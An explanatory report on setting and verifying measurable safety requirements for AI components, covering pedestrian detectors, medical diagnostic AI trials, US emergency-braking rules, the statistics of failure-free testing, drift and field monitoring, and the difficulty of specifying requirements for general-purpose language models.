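In ordinary software, an engineer can write a requirement to detect pedestrians carrying umbrellas, point to the code that meets it, and test that code. A trained detector has no code specific to that requirement, so if it misses someone with an umbrella, nobody can trace the error to one faulty instruction. TR 5469 explains that developers replace the specification with their choice of training data and loss function, the formula that scores the model's errors during training.

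Fixes are hard to separate too. In ordinary software, engineers usually design protections against different risks so that they don't interfere with each other, then verify each one alone. But if developers add 5,000 pictures of umbrellas to a training set, the new model may also behave differently towards people with prams, so the team has to test for both again.

The dataset is therefore the main place where engineers can state, before training, which situations the detector has to handle. TR 5469 gives four criteria for linking the data to the hazard analysis:

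- **Scenarios.** Do the datasets include every safety-relevant scenario from the hazard analysis? One such scenario is a child running out from between parked cars.
- **Variations.** For each risk, do the test data cover all reasonable variations of the situations that cause it? The child might be in a dark coat, in rain or partly behind a bin.
- **Amount and diversity.** For each of those situations, are the test data numerous and diverse enough to cover the states the trained system could be in? A thousand frames of the same child are much weaker evidence than one frame each of a thousand children.
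- **Stability.** Do the results stay the same when an input varies in ways that a person would consider unimportant, such as a slight change in brightness?

These criteria apply where someone can give the right answer for each test picture. They also depend on the hazard analysis, so a situation nobody thought of will be missing from both the analysis and the data. Even well-designed data do not guarantee that training will produce the intended behaviour.

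The stability criterion makes it even less plausible that misses are independent across the three looks. A stable detector gives similar answers to similar pictures, so when it misses a person in one frame, it will tend to miss the same person in the next. Stability is still desirable, because unstable results are hard to test.

Hawkins groups data requirements under four properties and reports how the example's dataset met them. The developers had about 52,000 images of 43 classes of traffic sign.

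| Property | Requirement | What the developers did |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Images resemble those from the car's camera and contain only UK road signs | Used German images from a comparable camera and removed signs that do not apply in the UK |
| Accuracy | Each labelled box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | Trained the labellers and checked random samples |
| Balance | Equal numbers of each sign | Merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and used fewer of the common speed-limit signs |
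| Completeness | Examples of every viable combination of conditions | Added synthetic images because there was too little heavy rain |

Completeness is hard to achieve. The example lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign, which makes 1,728 combinations. One image of each combination for each of the 43 classes would take 74,304 images, more than the whole dataset contains. Some combinations cannot occur, but Hawkins describes the list as simplified, so a full list would probably produce more. A team has to decide which combinations matter most for safety and explain why it left out the others.

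Synthetic images can fill some of the gaps. The developers used generative AI to add glare and rain to existing pictures, then inspected random samples. This helps only if the artificial rain affects the detector the way real rain does, which a person may not be able to judge by looking at the picture.

Test results can also change the domain. When testers added artificial haze, the selected model kept its score of 0.90 up to level 0.5 on the haze scale. If the road has thicker fog than that, the developers can collect more data and train again, or ask the carmaker to restrict the system to lighter fog. If the system is restricted, the carmaker has to ensure that the car recognises when the fog is too thick.

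### The stages of AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for organising this work. Each stage produces evidence and part of the argument for the safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) outlines the six stages. The right-hand column applies them to the pedestrian detector.

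| Stage | What the team does | Pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety assurance scoping | Describes the system and its surroundings, and records the component's safety requirements | Miss no more than 1 encounter in 2,000 |
| 2. Safety requirements assurance | Translates the requirements into terms that model developers can use | Find the person in at least one of three looks, by 31 metres |
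| 3. Data management | Writes and justifies data requirements, and prepares the data | Include umbrellas, prams and rain at dusk |
| 4. Model learning | Trains the model, tests it internally and records design decisions | Choose between candidate detectors |
| 5. Model verification | Checks the model independently against the requirements | Count missed encounters in data the developers have not used |
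| 6. Model deployment | Integrates the model and tests the whole system in realistic scenarios | Check that the car stops in time |

The team may have to return to an earlier stage, for example to the data if verification shows that the detector misses too many people at dusk. AMLAS assumes that the safety requirements it receives in the first stage are correct and leaves the evidence for them to the wider safety case. If the carmaker allowed 1 miss in 2,000 encounters but should have allowed only 1 in 20,000, a team could complete all six stages perfectly and still produce an unsafe detector.

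The original method is for supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. Imrie and colleagues adapt it to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. Reinforcement learning has no fixed set of labelled pictures, so the team writes a plan for training in a simulator and applies the four data properties to that plan. Accuracy then means that the simulator reproduces how the real world behaves, and completeness means that it covers enough of the operating environment.

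Their example is a delivery vehicle that has to cross an area containing unsafe zones. A hazard study finds that a total of about 20 time steps in those zones could seriously endanger the cargo, so 20 becomes the limit. The link between the hazard and this number is easy to follow. The collision requirement, that the vehicle will not hit the obstacle "with probability of 0.1", is less clear. It presumably means that a collision may happen on at most one mission in ten.

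### Preset limits for a retinopathy detector

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes that can lead to blindness. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system in any field of medicine to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images. It analyses photographs of the eyes of adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and reports only whether they have more than a mild form of the disease.

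*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes a test with two main measures: sensitivity, the percentage of people with the disease whom the system detects, and specificity, the percentage of people without it whom the system clears. Before the test, the developers discussed the limits with the FDA and set them at 85 percent for sensitivity and 82.5 percent for specificity. Sensitivity is the main safety measure because a missed patient may go untreated, while a false alarm leads to an appointment with an eye specialist.

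The trial enrolled 900 people at ten primary care practices in 2017. The practices' own staff, none of whom had photographed eyes before, took the photographs after four hours of training. Certified photographers then took wider, three-dimensional pictures of the same eyes, and three experts at a specialist reading centre graded them without seeing the AI's results. An outside company locked the AI system before the trial so that its maker could not change it.

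| Measure | Limit | Result | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

Of the 819 people whose results the researchers could fully analyse, 198 had the disease, and the system found 173 of them, a sensitivity of 87 percent. An almost identical version had reached 97 percent on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to less experienced photographers and more demanding reference pictures. If a requirement had specified only the laboratory dataset, testing would not have revealed this difference.

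The 85 percent sensitivity limit was also weaker than it appears, because the researchers compared it with their best estimate, 87.2 percent. They formally tested only whether sensitivity was above 75 percent. The interval goes down to 81.8 percent, so the trial did not rule out a true sensitivity below 85 percent. A stricter standard would have required the whole interval to lie above 85 percent.

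Partway through the trial, the researchers began recruiting people with high blood sugar to include enough cases. They corrected specificity for this but not sensitivity. The system detected everyone with the more severe grades of retinopathy, so its sensitivity could be lower in a clinic where more of the cases are mild.

The AI returned "insufficient image quality" for another 33 people, ten of whom had the disease. If a clinic sent those ten home, the system would have found 173 of 208 cases, or 83 percent. A complete requirement therefore has to specify what the clinic does with patients whose images are unusable.

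The trial excluded people with persistent vision loss, blurred vision, floaters or previous retinal surgery. It used one model of camera to take the pictures for the AI. It was not designed to measure how well the system handles other eye diseases, and the AI did not flag 6 of the 11 people with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma. The trial also did not follow patients to find out whether those referred received treatment or kept their sight. These questions matter more as use grows, and *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* cites the manufacturer's report that over 1,000 clinics have the system.

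The limits apply to one product, not to all retinopathy detectors. A US regulation, which Innolitics reproduces, requires makers of retinal diagnostic software to base its verification on a comprehensive hazard analysis, but the limits can still differ. Innolitics' *K221183*, a copy of the FDA record for a detector called AEYE-DS, gives limits of 82 percent for sensitivity and 87 percent for specificity. AEYE-DS was allowed to miss more patients than IDx-DR but had to raise fewer false alarms. Its actual results, 93 and 91 percent, were above both products' limits.

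Innolitics' *K213037* records that the maker of IDx-DR assessed a later version, 2.3, in 2022 on data from the original trial instead of running a new trial of the same kind. This is a fair way to compare two versions on the same patients, but it cannot show whether patients or cameras have changed since 2017.

### The US rule on automatic emergency braking

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127) sets requirements for the whole car. Its text in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, is titled *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* and covers cars and light trucks of up to 4,536 kilograms. The standard doesn't prescribe a camera, a radar or an AI model, so carmakers have to work out how good a detector must be for the car to pass.

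To pass the pedestrian collision tests, the car must warn the driver and brake without touching the test vehicle or the pedestrian mannequin.

| Mannequin | Car's speed in km/h | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Adult crossing from the right | 10 to 60 | Daylight and darkness |
| Adult crossing quickly from the left | 10 to 60 | Daylight |
| Child crossing from behind parked cars | 10 to 50 | Daylight |
| Adult standing in the car's path | 10 to 55 | Daylight and darkness |
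| Adult walking ahead in the same direction | 10 to 65 | Daylight and darkness |

The car must avoid hitting a stopped vehicle ahead at 10 to 80 kilometres an hour with no help from the driver, and at 70 to 100 if the driver brakes as well. Testers can choose any speed within these ranges, so a carmaker cannot tune its system to a single speed.

Two further tests check for false alarms. The car drives at 80 kilometres an hour, first over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks and then between two parked cars. In both tests, the system must add less than 0.25 g of braking (about 2.5 metres per second squared) to what the driver applies. These tests are useful, especially for radar, but they cover only two of the many things that a system could wrongly detect as an obstacle.

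The tests leave out much of ordinary driving. They take place on a dry, level or nearly level road, with no rain or fog, and never beneath a bridge or overhead sign. Daylight tests need at least 2,000 lux and dark tests no more than 0.2 lux, so neither covers dusk or most street lighting. A detector that misses people with umbrellas at dusk could pass every test. The tests also include no cyclists, and no children in the dark.

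The required speeds also go beyond the tested ones. Automatic braking must operate at up to 73 kilometres an hour for pedestrians and 145 for vehicles ahead, but the tests stop at 65 and 100, so no test checks whether the system avoids a collision at the higher speeds.

eCFR gives no permitted failure rate and no minimum number of test runs. Any contact is a failure, which sounds stricter than a limit of 1 in 1,000. But a car that hits the mannequin in one run out of ten would still pass a single run 90 percent of the time. Passing FMVSS 127 is therefore not evidence that a detector meets the 1-in-2,000 requirement, and the carmaker needs separate evidence for that.

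As of December 2026, no carmaker has to comply with the rule yet. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued it in May 2024 and gave most manufacturers until 1 September 2029. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports the agency's estimate that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year and prevent more than 24,000 injuries. A carmakers' association challenged the rule in court in January 2025, and the case was still on hold in April 2026.

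On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline to 1 September 2031. The 2029 deadline remains in force unless the agency adopts the change, although the title of its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, suggests a final decision. In preliminary tests of 2025 models, current systems had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. NHTSA is asking for data on false alarms and the dangers of unexpected braking. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a road safety group, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which calls the delay unnecessary and says it further endangers road users.

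## Testing the component before and after release

Running the pedestrian detector through 2,000 encounters without a miss does not show that it misses fewer than 1 in 2,000. A detector that misses 1 in 2,000 on average would pass that test about 37 percent of the time. The tester needs to run enough encounters that such a detector would be unlikely to pass.

### How many tests a claim needs

If a component fails on each demand with probability p, its chance of getting through n independent tests without failing is (1 − p)^n. Testers commonly want that chance to be no more than 5 percent for a component that is only just unacceptable. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives the number of tests:

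n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Testers round the result up to a whole number. For 99 percent confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05.

| Failure probability to rule out | Failure-free tests, 95 percent confidence | Failure-free tests, 99 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 2,000 (the detector) | 5,990 | 9,209 |

For small p, the formula is about 3 ÷ p at 95 percent confidence and 4.6 ÷ p at 99 percent. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) uses the same multiples in its tables for the safety integrity levels.

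Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that "95 percent confidence" usually means that software worse than the limit would pass all the tests at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that this particular detector has a 95 percent chance of being good enough, because that chance also depends on how likely the detector was to be good before anyone tested it.

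The failure-free test can reject good detectors. One that misses 1 encounter in 20,000, ten times better than required, would still fail about one time in four. A tester can allow some failures, but then has to run more tests. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give the general binomial rule. To allow up to k failures, the tester adds up the probabilities of seeing 0, 1, 2 and so on through k failures from a component exactly at the limit, and increases the number of tests until the total is no more than 5 percent.

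| Misses allowed | Encounters needed to show fewer than 1 miss in 2,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5,990 |
| 1 | About 9,500 |
| 2 | About 12,600 |
| 3 | About 15,500 |
| 10 | About 33,900 |

The longer tests are fairer to the maker. A detector that misses 1 encounter in 6,000 would pass the failure-free test only 37 percent of the time, but the test that allows ten misses about 97 percent of the time.

The tester has to choose a row of the table before testing starts. Suppose the tester plans 5,990 encounters, sees one miss, and carries on to 9,500 in the hope of seeing no more. A detector exactly at the limit then has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5 percent to about 7.6 percent. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) warns that a classifier can also look more reliable than it is if the tester chooses its operating point, the setting that trades misses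 against false alarms, after seeing the results.

A developer who fixes the detector after a miss may want to discard the miss and restart the count. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites earlier work by Littlewood and Wright that found it more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume the fix changed nothing. If the miss came at encounter 500, the table would require about 9,000 more encounters with the miss kept in the record, compared with 5,990 after a restart. But restarting is stricter if the miss came after about encounter 3,500. Retraining can also affect how well the detector recognizes other pedestrians, so a full new count is hard to avoid.

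### When the formula fails

The formula assumes that the tests are independent draws from the operational profile, which is how often each kind of input or situation occurs in real use. It also assumes that the tester recognises every failure and that the component stays the same.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) shows how much the profile matters, using the example of an AI system that tells cats from dogs. The system correctly identifies 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs reports 94 percent accuracy, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs reports 86 percent. With Germany's ratio of about four cats to three dogs, the true figure is 90.7 percent. Either tester could have calculated this by weighting the results for cats and dogs, but only if they knew the ratio.

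Test sets with the same number of test cases for each combination of conditions have the same problem. Equal numbers help reveal which conditions cause trouble, and the traffic-sign example used them to balance its data. But pooling the results gives a failure rate for conditions in which heavy fog is as common as clear weather.

For software with a record of past use, Ladkin and Littlewood require the distribution of future inputs to be identical to that of past inputs, "Not merely similar; but identical." In their example, a rare combination of inputs switches the software into a maintenance mode. The supplier's records contain no such combination, so they can show a long run of successes. If the combination occasionally occurs in the buyer's plant, the software will stop doing its job there. In another case, a developer assured assessors that some software did not depend on GPS. When the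 assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended.

A carmaker can measure the operational profile, weight the test results by it, and check how much the overall result changes if the weights are wrong. This is more realistic than trying to prove that next year's streets will be identical to last year's.

Test results can easily fail to be independent when the test data come from video. Suppose a tester has 60 videos, each of a different pedestrian, and takes 100 frames from each. If a detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame misses that pedestrian in all 100, the tester has only 60 independent tests, not the 6,000 that would be enough for the detector's requirement. Sixty successes support a claim of fewer than about 1 miss in 20, which is a hundred times weaker than the claim 6,000 independent successes would support.

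How closely errors in successive frames are related depends on why the detector fails. *The missing link* (2021) compares two causes of error in locating an oncoming car. Rain or snow can disturb each measurement separately, so the errors can be independent. If the car's surface reflects badly, the next measurement is affected too. Gottschalk and colleagues assume that frames are closely related if the car has moved less than a metre between them and largely unrelated after ten metres. That seems optimistic for a detector that always misses people with umbrellas, because it would keep missing the same person however far the car moved.

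In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) count each decision by the software as one test, instead of each camera or radar sample. They add that successive decisions may still depend on one another, so independence is "only approximate, at best". Even whole encounters, the unit in the pedestrian detector's requirement, may depend on one another if many come from the same street on the same evening.

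Salako and Zhao show how clustered failures affect a test, using a simple model with one parameter for how often the software fails and another, λ, for the probability that one failure is followed by another. Suppose the detector misses 1 encounter in 2,000 overall, but λ is 0.9 because the test route keeps returning to the same badly lit crossing. The misses then come in runs of ten on average, with long gaps between runs. This detector would have about a 74 percent chance of passing 5,990 encounters without a miss, compared with 5 percent if misses were independent. The tester would need about 59,900 encounters to reduce that chance to 5 percent.

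*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that when test results may be clustered, a record with no failures can sometimes give less confidence than one with some. This is plausibly because a few scattered failures are evidence that the tests differ from one another, whereas an unbroken run of successes could come from repeating much the same test.

Labels need to be far more accurate than the detector. If 1 test label in 1,000 marks a pedestrian who isn't there, the tester will record about six false failures in 5,990 encounters. Failing to label a pedestrian who is there is more dangerous, because the person marking the pictures may overlook the same dark figure that the detector missed, and the miss then counts as a success. If the tester notices only 80 percent of misses, the test needs about 7,500 encounters instead of 5,990.

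An image sometimes cannot show whether a decision was right. If a monitor makes a car brake and no accident follows, the safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad describe how assessors can reconstruct what would have happened if the car had not braked, but the result depends on the assessors' model of how the car and other road users would have behaved. The log must also record the type of each failure. Salako and Muhammad give the example of a hypothetical log of 50,000 decisions with two missed dangers and two false alarms. An assessor who sees only "four failures" cannot tell how many were dangerous, and Salako and Muhammad find that even cautious use of such data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

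The last condition, that the component stays the same, fails whenever the developer retrains the model, and it can fail when the carmaker changes the camera or processor. The old results are still useful evidence about the new version, but the tester can no longer simply add the old and new encounters together.

### Very rare failures

For software that runs continuously, testers count hours instead of encounters. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the software fails less than once per billion hours takes about three billion failure-free hours, or 342,000 years. A thousand cars driving day and night would need 342 years, and their software would have to stay unchanged throughout.

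Two papers set out this limit in 1993. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA discussed systems such as flight controls, which may be allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, one copy would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

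Butler and Finelli also considered whether developers could avoid the wait by finding and fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.00077 after the sixth. If the trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the flight-control target. The last bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

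Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, came to a similar conclusion after examining testing, redundancy and good engineering practice in turn. Each kind of evidence becomes insufficient as the requirement gets stricter, and combining them still falls far short of what some systems need. In a retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) objected to being credited with a fixed limit such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system, the evidence available and how much testing somebody can pay for.

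The limit is far less severe for a system that acts rarely. The chemical tank's shut-off is allowed to fail on 1 demand in 2,000, so it needs the same 5,990 tests as the detector. Real demands come every five years, so waiting for them would take about 30,000 years. But if engineers can stage a realistic demand every minute, they can finish in just over four days. This doesn't shorten testing for software that makes ten decisions a second, because it has no long waits between decisions.

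Redundancy can also reduce the testing needed, but it helps less when detectors tend to fail together. If two detectors fail independently and the car brakes when either responds, each can miss 1 encounter in 45 and the pair will miss about 1 in 2,000. Each detector then needs only about 165 failure-free tests, according to a formula from Gottschalk and colleagues. But when they trained networks separately on simple image tasks, the errors of even the most dissimilar networks had a correlation of about 0.6, on a scale where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that the networks always fail together. With that correlation, the pair would miss about 1 encounter in 73. Using different sensors reduced the correlation further, but not enough to achieve the full reduction in testing.

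Gottschalk and colleagues also estimated the cost of showing directly that a car's AI perception is safe enough for the car to drive better than people do in Germany. The lowest estimate was 1.5 trillion labelled pictures, costing 1.16 trillion euros, or about a third of Germany's annual output. Even that amount rules out a direct test, and the highest estimate was more than 40,000 times as much. The range is so wide partly because they had to guess how much safer than people the cars should be.

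### Simulation, prior evidence and scenario tests

A simulator can run billions of hours on many computers at once, and can include collisions that would be too dangerous to stage on a road. It also labels its own pictures. Relying on the results assumes that the detector behaves in the simulator as it does on the road. The Bureau of Indian Standards text of TR 5469 recommends physical tests to check that the two agree and to find hazards that nobody thought to simulate. Littlewood and Strigini point out that once tests are easy to run in large numbers, the main source of doubt becomes whether the test equipment and the program that judges the answers are correct, rather than how many tests were run.

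Prior evidence can reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose an assessor has good reasons, perhaps from an earlier version, to be 90 percent sure that the detector misses 1 encounter in 20,000. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the only alternative is that it misses 1 in 2,000. By Bayes' theorem, about 1,660 failure-free encounters raise the assessor's confidence to 95 percent. An assessor who starts at 50 percent needs about 6,540, which is more than the classical formula requires.

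The saving therefore comes from the assessor's initial belief, which somebody has to justify. In conservative Bayesian inference, which Salako and Zhao use, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method finds the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with them. Sometimes the resulting confidence is zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* argues that this result only shows how little the evidence had ruled out, and is not excessively cautious.

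Scenario testing concentrates on difficult situations. If 1 encounter in 100 involves a child running out from behind a parked car, a random sample of 5,990 encounters contains only about 60 of them. A tester could instead stage 3,000 such encounters. If the detector missed none, the tester could reasonably conclude that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 of these children, which adds less than 1 miss per 100,000 encounters to the overall rate.

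That calculation needs the figure of 1 in 100, which again comes from the operational profile, and a list that includes every important scenario. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025), as Salako and Muhammad summarise it, calls for firmer rules on when to stop testing, how to estimate the remaining risk and how to justify claims about a simulator's realism. Without such rules, passing 10,000 scenarios does not establish how safe the component will be in use.

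### Unfamiliar inputs, drift and field monitoring

After release, the detector will receive inputs unlike those it was trained on. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews ways to recognise them. It uses a traffic-sign detector to distinguish three cases. In the first, the sign is outside the operational design domain, such as a Chinese sign for a car made for Europe. In the second, the sign is inside the domain, but the training data may have contained too few examples of it, as with a rare European sign. In the third, the data may have been adequate, but training still left a gap in what the detector learned.

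Like a monitor, a part that flags unfamiliar inputs needs its own performance limits. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the part flags 95 percent of these but also 1 percent of ordinary inputs. Only about 1 flag in 12 would be correct, and a car that slowed down for every flag would usually do so unnecessarily. The part would also miss errors on ordinary pictures, such as a pedestrian mistaken for a statue.

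Drift is a change in inputs or surroundings after release that makes earlier test results less valid. Suppose the detector misses 1 encounter in 10,000 in good conditions and 1 in 500 on rainy nights. If 10% of encounters happen on rainy nights, it misses about 1 in 3,450 overall and meets its requirement. If that share rises to 30%, it misses about 1 in 1,500 and no longer meets the requirement.

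Hodge and colleagues call this kind of drift covariate shift, meaning that the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same. The weather can cause it, and so can the car itself if the camera mounting works loose and the pictures blur. In other cases the right answer changes, for example when a road authority gives an old sign a new meaning. A check only for unfamiliar pictures would not detect that change.

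TR 5469 recommends collecting performance data during use and intervening if the assumptions behind the safety argument stop being true. Monitoring the rarest and most serious cases directly is slow. If each car has one such encounter every 20 years, a fleet of 10,000 cars has 500 a year. If the component misses 1 in 2,000, the maker expects one miss every four years, or one every two years if the miss rate doubles. Nobody could reliably tell the difference in the first year. With a fleet of 30 million cars, the maker could detect the doubling quickly, but only because hundreds more people had been hit.

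Carmakers can get earlier warning from ordinary driving. Whenever a driver brakes for a pedestrian, the car can record whether the detector had found that person. This provides far more data, though the sample leans towards people whom an attentive driver could see. Carmakers can also track the detector's inputs, such as the share of dark or blurred pictures, without knowing whether the detector was right. A change in the inputs is a reason to test again, though it doesn't prove that performance has fallen.

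Somebody also has to review the recordings. In the US Safety Pilot Model Deployment, a large trial of warning systems in cars that exchange data with each other, researchers recorded vehicle data ten times a second along with video. Salako and Muhammad report that analysts later reviewed the records and noted the road, weather, light and what the driver was doing. Without that work, researchers could not have used the recordings to tell valid warnings from false and missing ones.

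### Changes approved in advance

When a model drifts, its maker has reason to retrain it, but retraining changes the component that the regulator assessed. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration handles this with predetermined change control plans. The maker lists its planned changes, explains how it will make and test each one, and assesses the risks. If the FDA authorises the device together with its plan, the maker can release those changes without applying again. The FDA finalised guidance on these plans at the end of 2024, and TechTarget notes that the recommendations are not binding.

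A plan works best when it is written like a performance standard. For example, the maker of a retinopathy detector might plan to support a second camera model, and promise to release the change only if the detector finds at least 85 percent of cases in 400 new patients photographed with that camera. An inspector could not check a plan that only promised to "improve accuracy with new data," because it sets no target.

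Repeated changes also make a passing result less reliable. If an unacceptable version has a 5 percent chance of passing a test, and a maker submits ten such versions to separate tests, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 percent. Reusing the same test patients causes a different problem, because developers gradually learn what works on those patients. A good plan would therefore limit the number of attempts and require new test data for important changes.

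### How narrow medical AI has fared

The best evidence for a medical AI component comes from a Swedish breast-screening trial. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the trial in January in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, identifies the system as Transpara version 1.7.0.

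| Measure | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Counting them helps with the labelling problem, because a later diagnosis can reveal a tumour that a radiologist overlooked and so could not label correctly at screening.

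The trial also set a limit in advance that the AI-supported group could have no more than 20 percent more interval cancers than the control group. The actual rate was 12 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. Because the upper end was below the 20 percent limit, the AI-supported method passed. The trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes no difference and a small increase. The improvement in detection at screening was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but it appeared only for invasive cancers and not for those still confined to where they began.

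This shows that a measurable requirement can work for AI with one defined function when the AI is tested under real conditions and with a fair comparison. The requirement applied to radiologists working with the AI, so the result can't support using the AI alone. The result also doesn't automatically apply to another version of the AI, or to a country that screens differently. The results appeared three years after the last woman joined the study, and software makers rarely leave a product unchanged for that long.

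*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined whether US devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. MedTech Dive reports that 60 of the 950 devices in the study, about 6 percent, had a total of 182 recalls. Devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. The most common causes of recalls were errors in diagnosis or measurement, and about 43 percent of recalls came within a year of authorisation. Healthcare Brew (2025) reports that the US health department said it could not confirm the study's numbers.

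Two other studies, each covering 903 devices, found a similar pattern. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* counted 43 recalled devices, half of them recalled within about 1.2 years of authorisation. Only 13 of the 43 had a reported clinical performance study. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* found that devices were more likely to be recalled when information about clinical studies was missing.

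The recalls are stronger evidence of how little testing many devices had than of whether performance standards work. Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route. As *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* explains, the maker has to show "substantial equivalence" to an existing device, but does not necessarily have to test the new one on future patients. Devices that take this route can still face stricter testing. For example, the retinopathy detector AEYE-DS had to meet preset limits for sensitivity and specificity.

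None of these studies can show that missing validation caused the recalls. Lee and colleagues also looked at whether the maker was publicly traded, and such companies may sell more devices and so have more users to notice faults. A recall can be anything from a software correction to a withdrawal from the market, and few of these devices were formally withdrawn. The number of recalls also depends on people reporting problems. If a device misses a tumour and nobody traces the error to the device, that error cannot lead to a recall.

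## Why the requirement is hard to write for a general-purpose model

The Swedish researchers could set a limit on interval cancers in advance because the AI had one job, helping radiologists read mammograms. A general-purpose language model has no single job, because anyone can ask it about anything. The steps that produced a requirement for the pedestrian detector can still be tried on one case, in which a man tells the model that his chest feels tight.

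### The component procedure applied to health advice

The procedure begins with the hazards. An obvious one is that the man is having a heart attack, reads a reassuring answer and goes to bed. But the same model also answers a girl with an eating disorder who asks how little she can eat, and a carer who asks whether to crush a tablet for someone who can't swallow it. Crushing a slow-release tablet can release the whole dose at once. The detector's analyst could work outwards from one camera and one set of brakes, but the analyst of a general-purpose model has to imagine the people who might use it and can't know when the list of hazards is complete.

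The second step is to define the safety function. The nearest equivalent to "the car shall brake in time" might be "the model shall tell anyone with symptoms of a heart attack to call an ambulance". That suits the man who has symptoms, but not the nurse checking her memory or the novelist writing a scene. Engineers normally settle such conflicts by looking at the intended use, which is the purpose, users and setting the maker specifies for a product. A general-purpose model's intended use, such as "helping people with their questions", is too broad to settle them.

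A regulator could make the rule equally broad and require that the model not harm its users. Coglianese and Crum point out that people sometimes call such binding principles performance-based, but because nobody can measure compliance, they work more like legal liability imposed after harm occurs.

The tolerable failure rate then depends on who else asks the same question. Suppose a health authority will tolerate one person with a heart attack being wrongly reassured for every 100,000 people who ask about a tight chest. In an app for adults with chest pain, perhaps 1 user in 50 is having a heart attack, so the app is allowed to miss 1 heart attack in 2,000. Among everyone who types the same words into a general-purpose model, including the nurse and the novelist, the share might be 1 in 500. The same tolerance then allows 1 miss in 200, a limit ten times looser, although the man is in just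 as much danger.

Nobody can assign the model its share of the permitted failures either. The carmaker allotted half of them to the detector because it knew how often the camera, software and brakes failed. Once the model has answered, the rest of the system is the man's judgement and perhaps his wife's, and nobody knows how often those fail.

The detector's operational design domain was city streets at up to 50 kilometres an hour, and ordinary software could reject a picture that was too dark. For the model, the conditions include the user's language and age, whether the user is drunk or frightened, and how much the user leaves out. The man, for example, may not mention that he had a heart attack two years ago. A developer can declare some of these conditions outside the domain, but then needs a way to recognise them. If the frightened man and the novelist type the same sentence, no check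 on the text alone can tell them apart.

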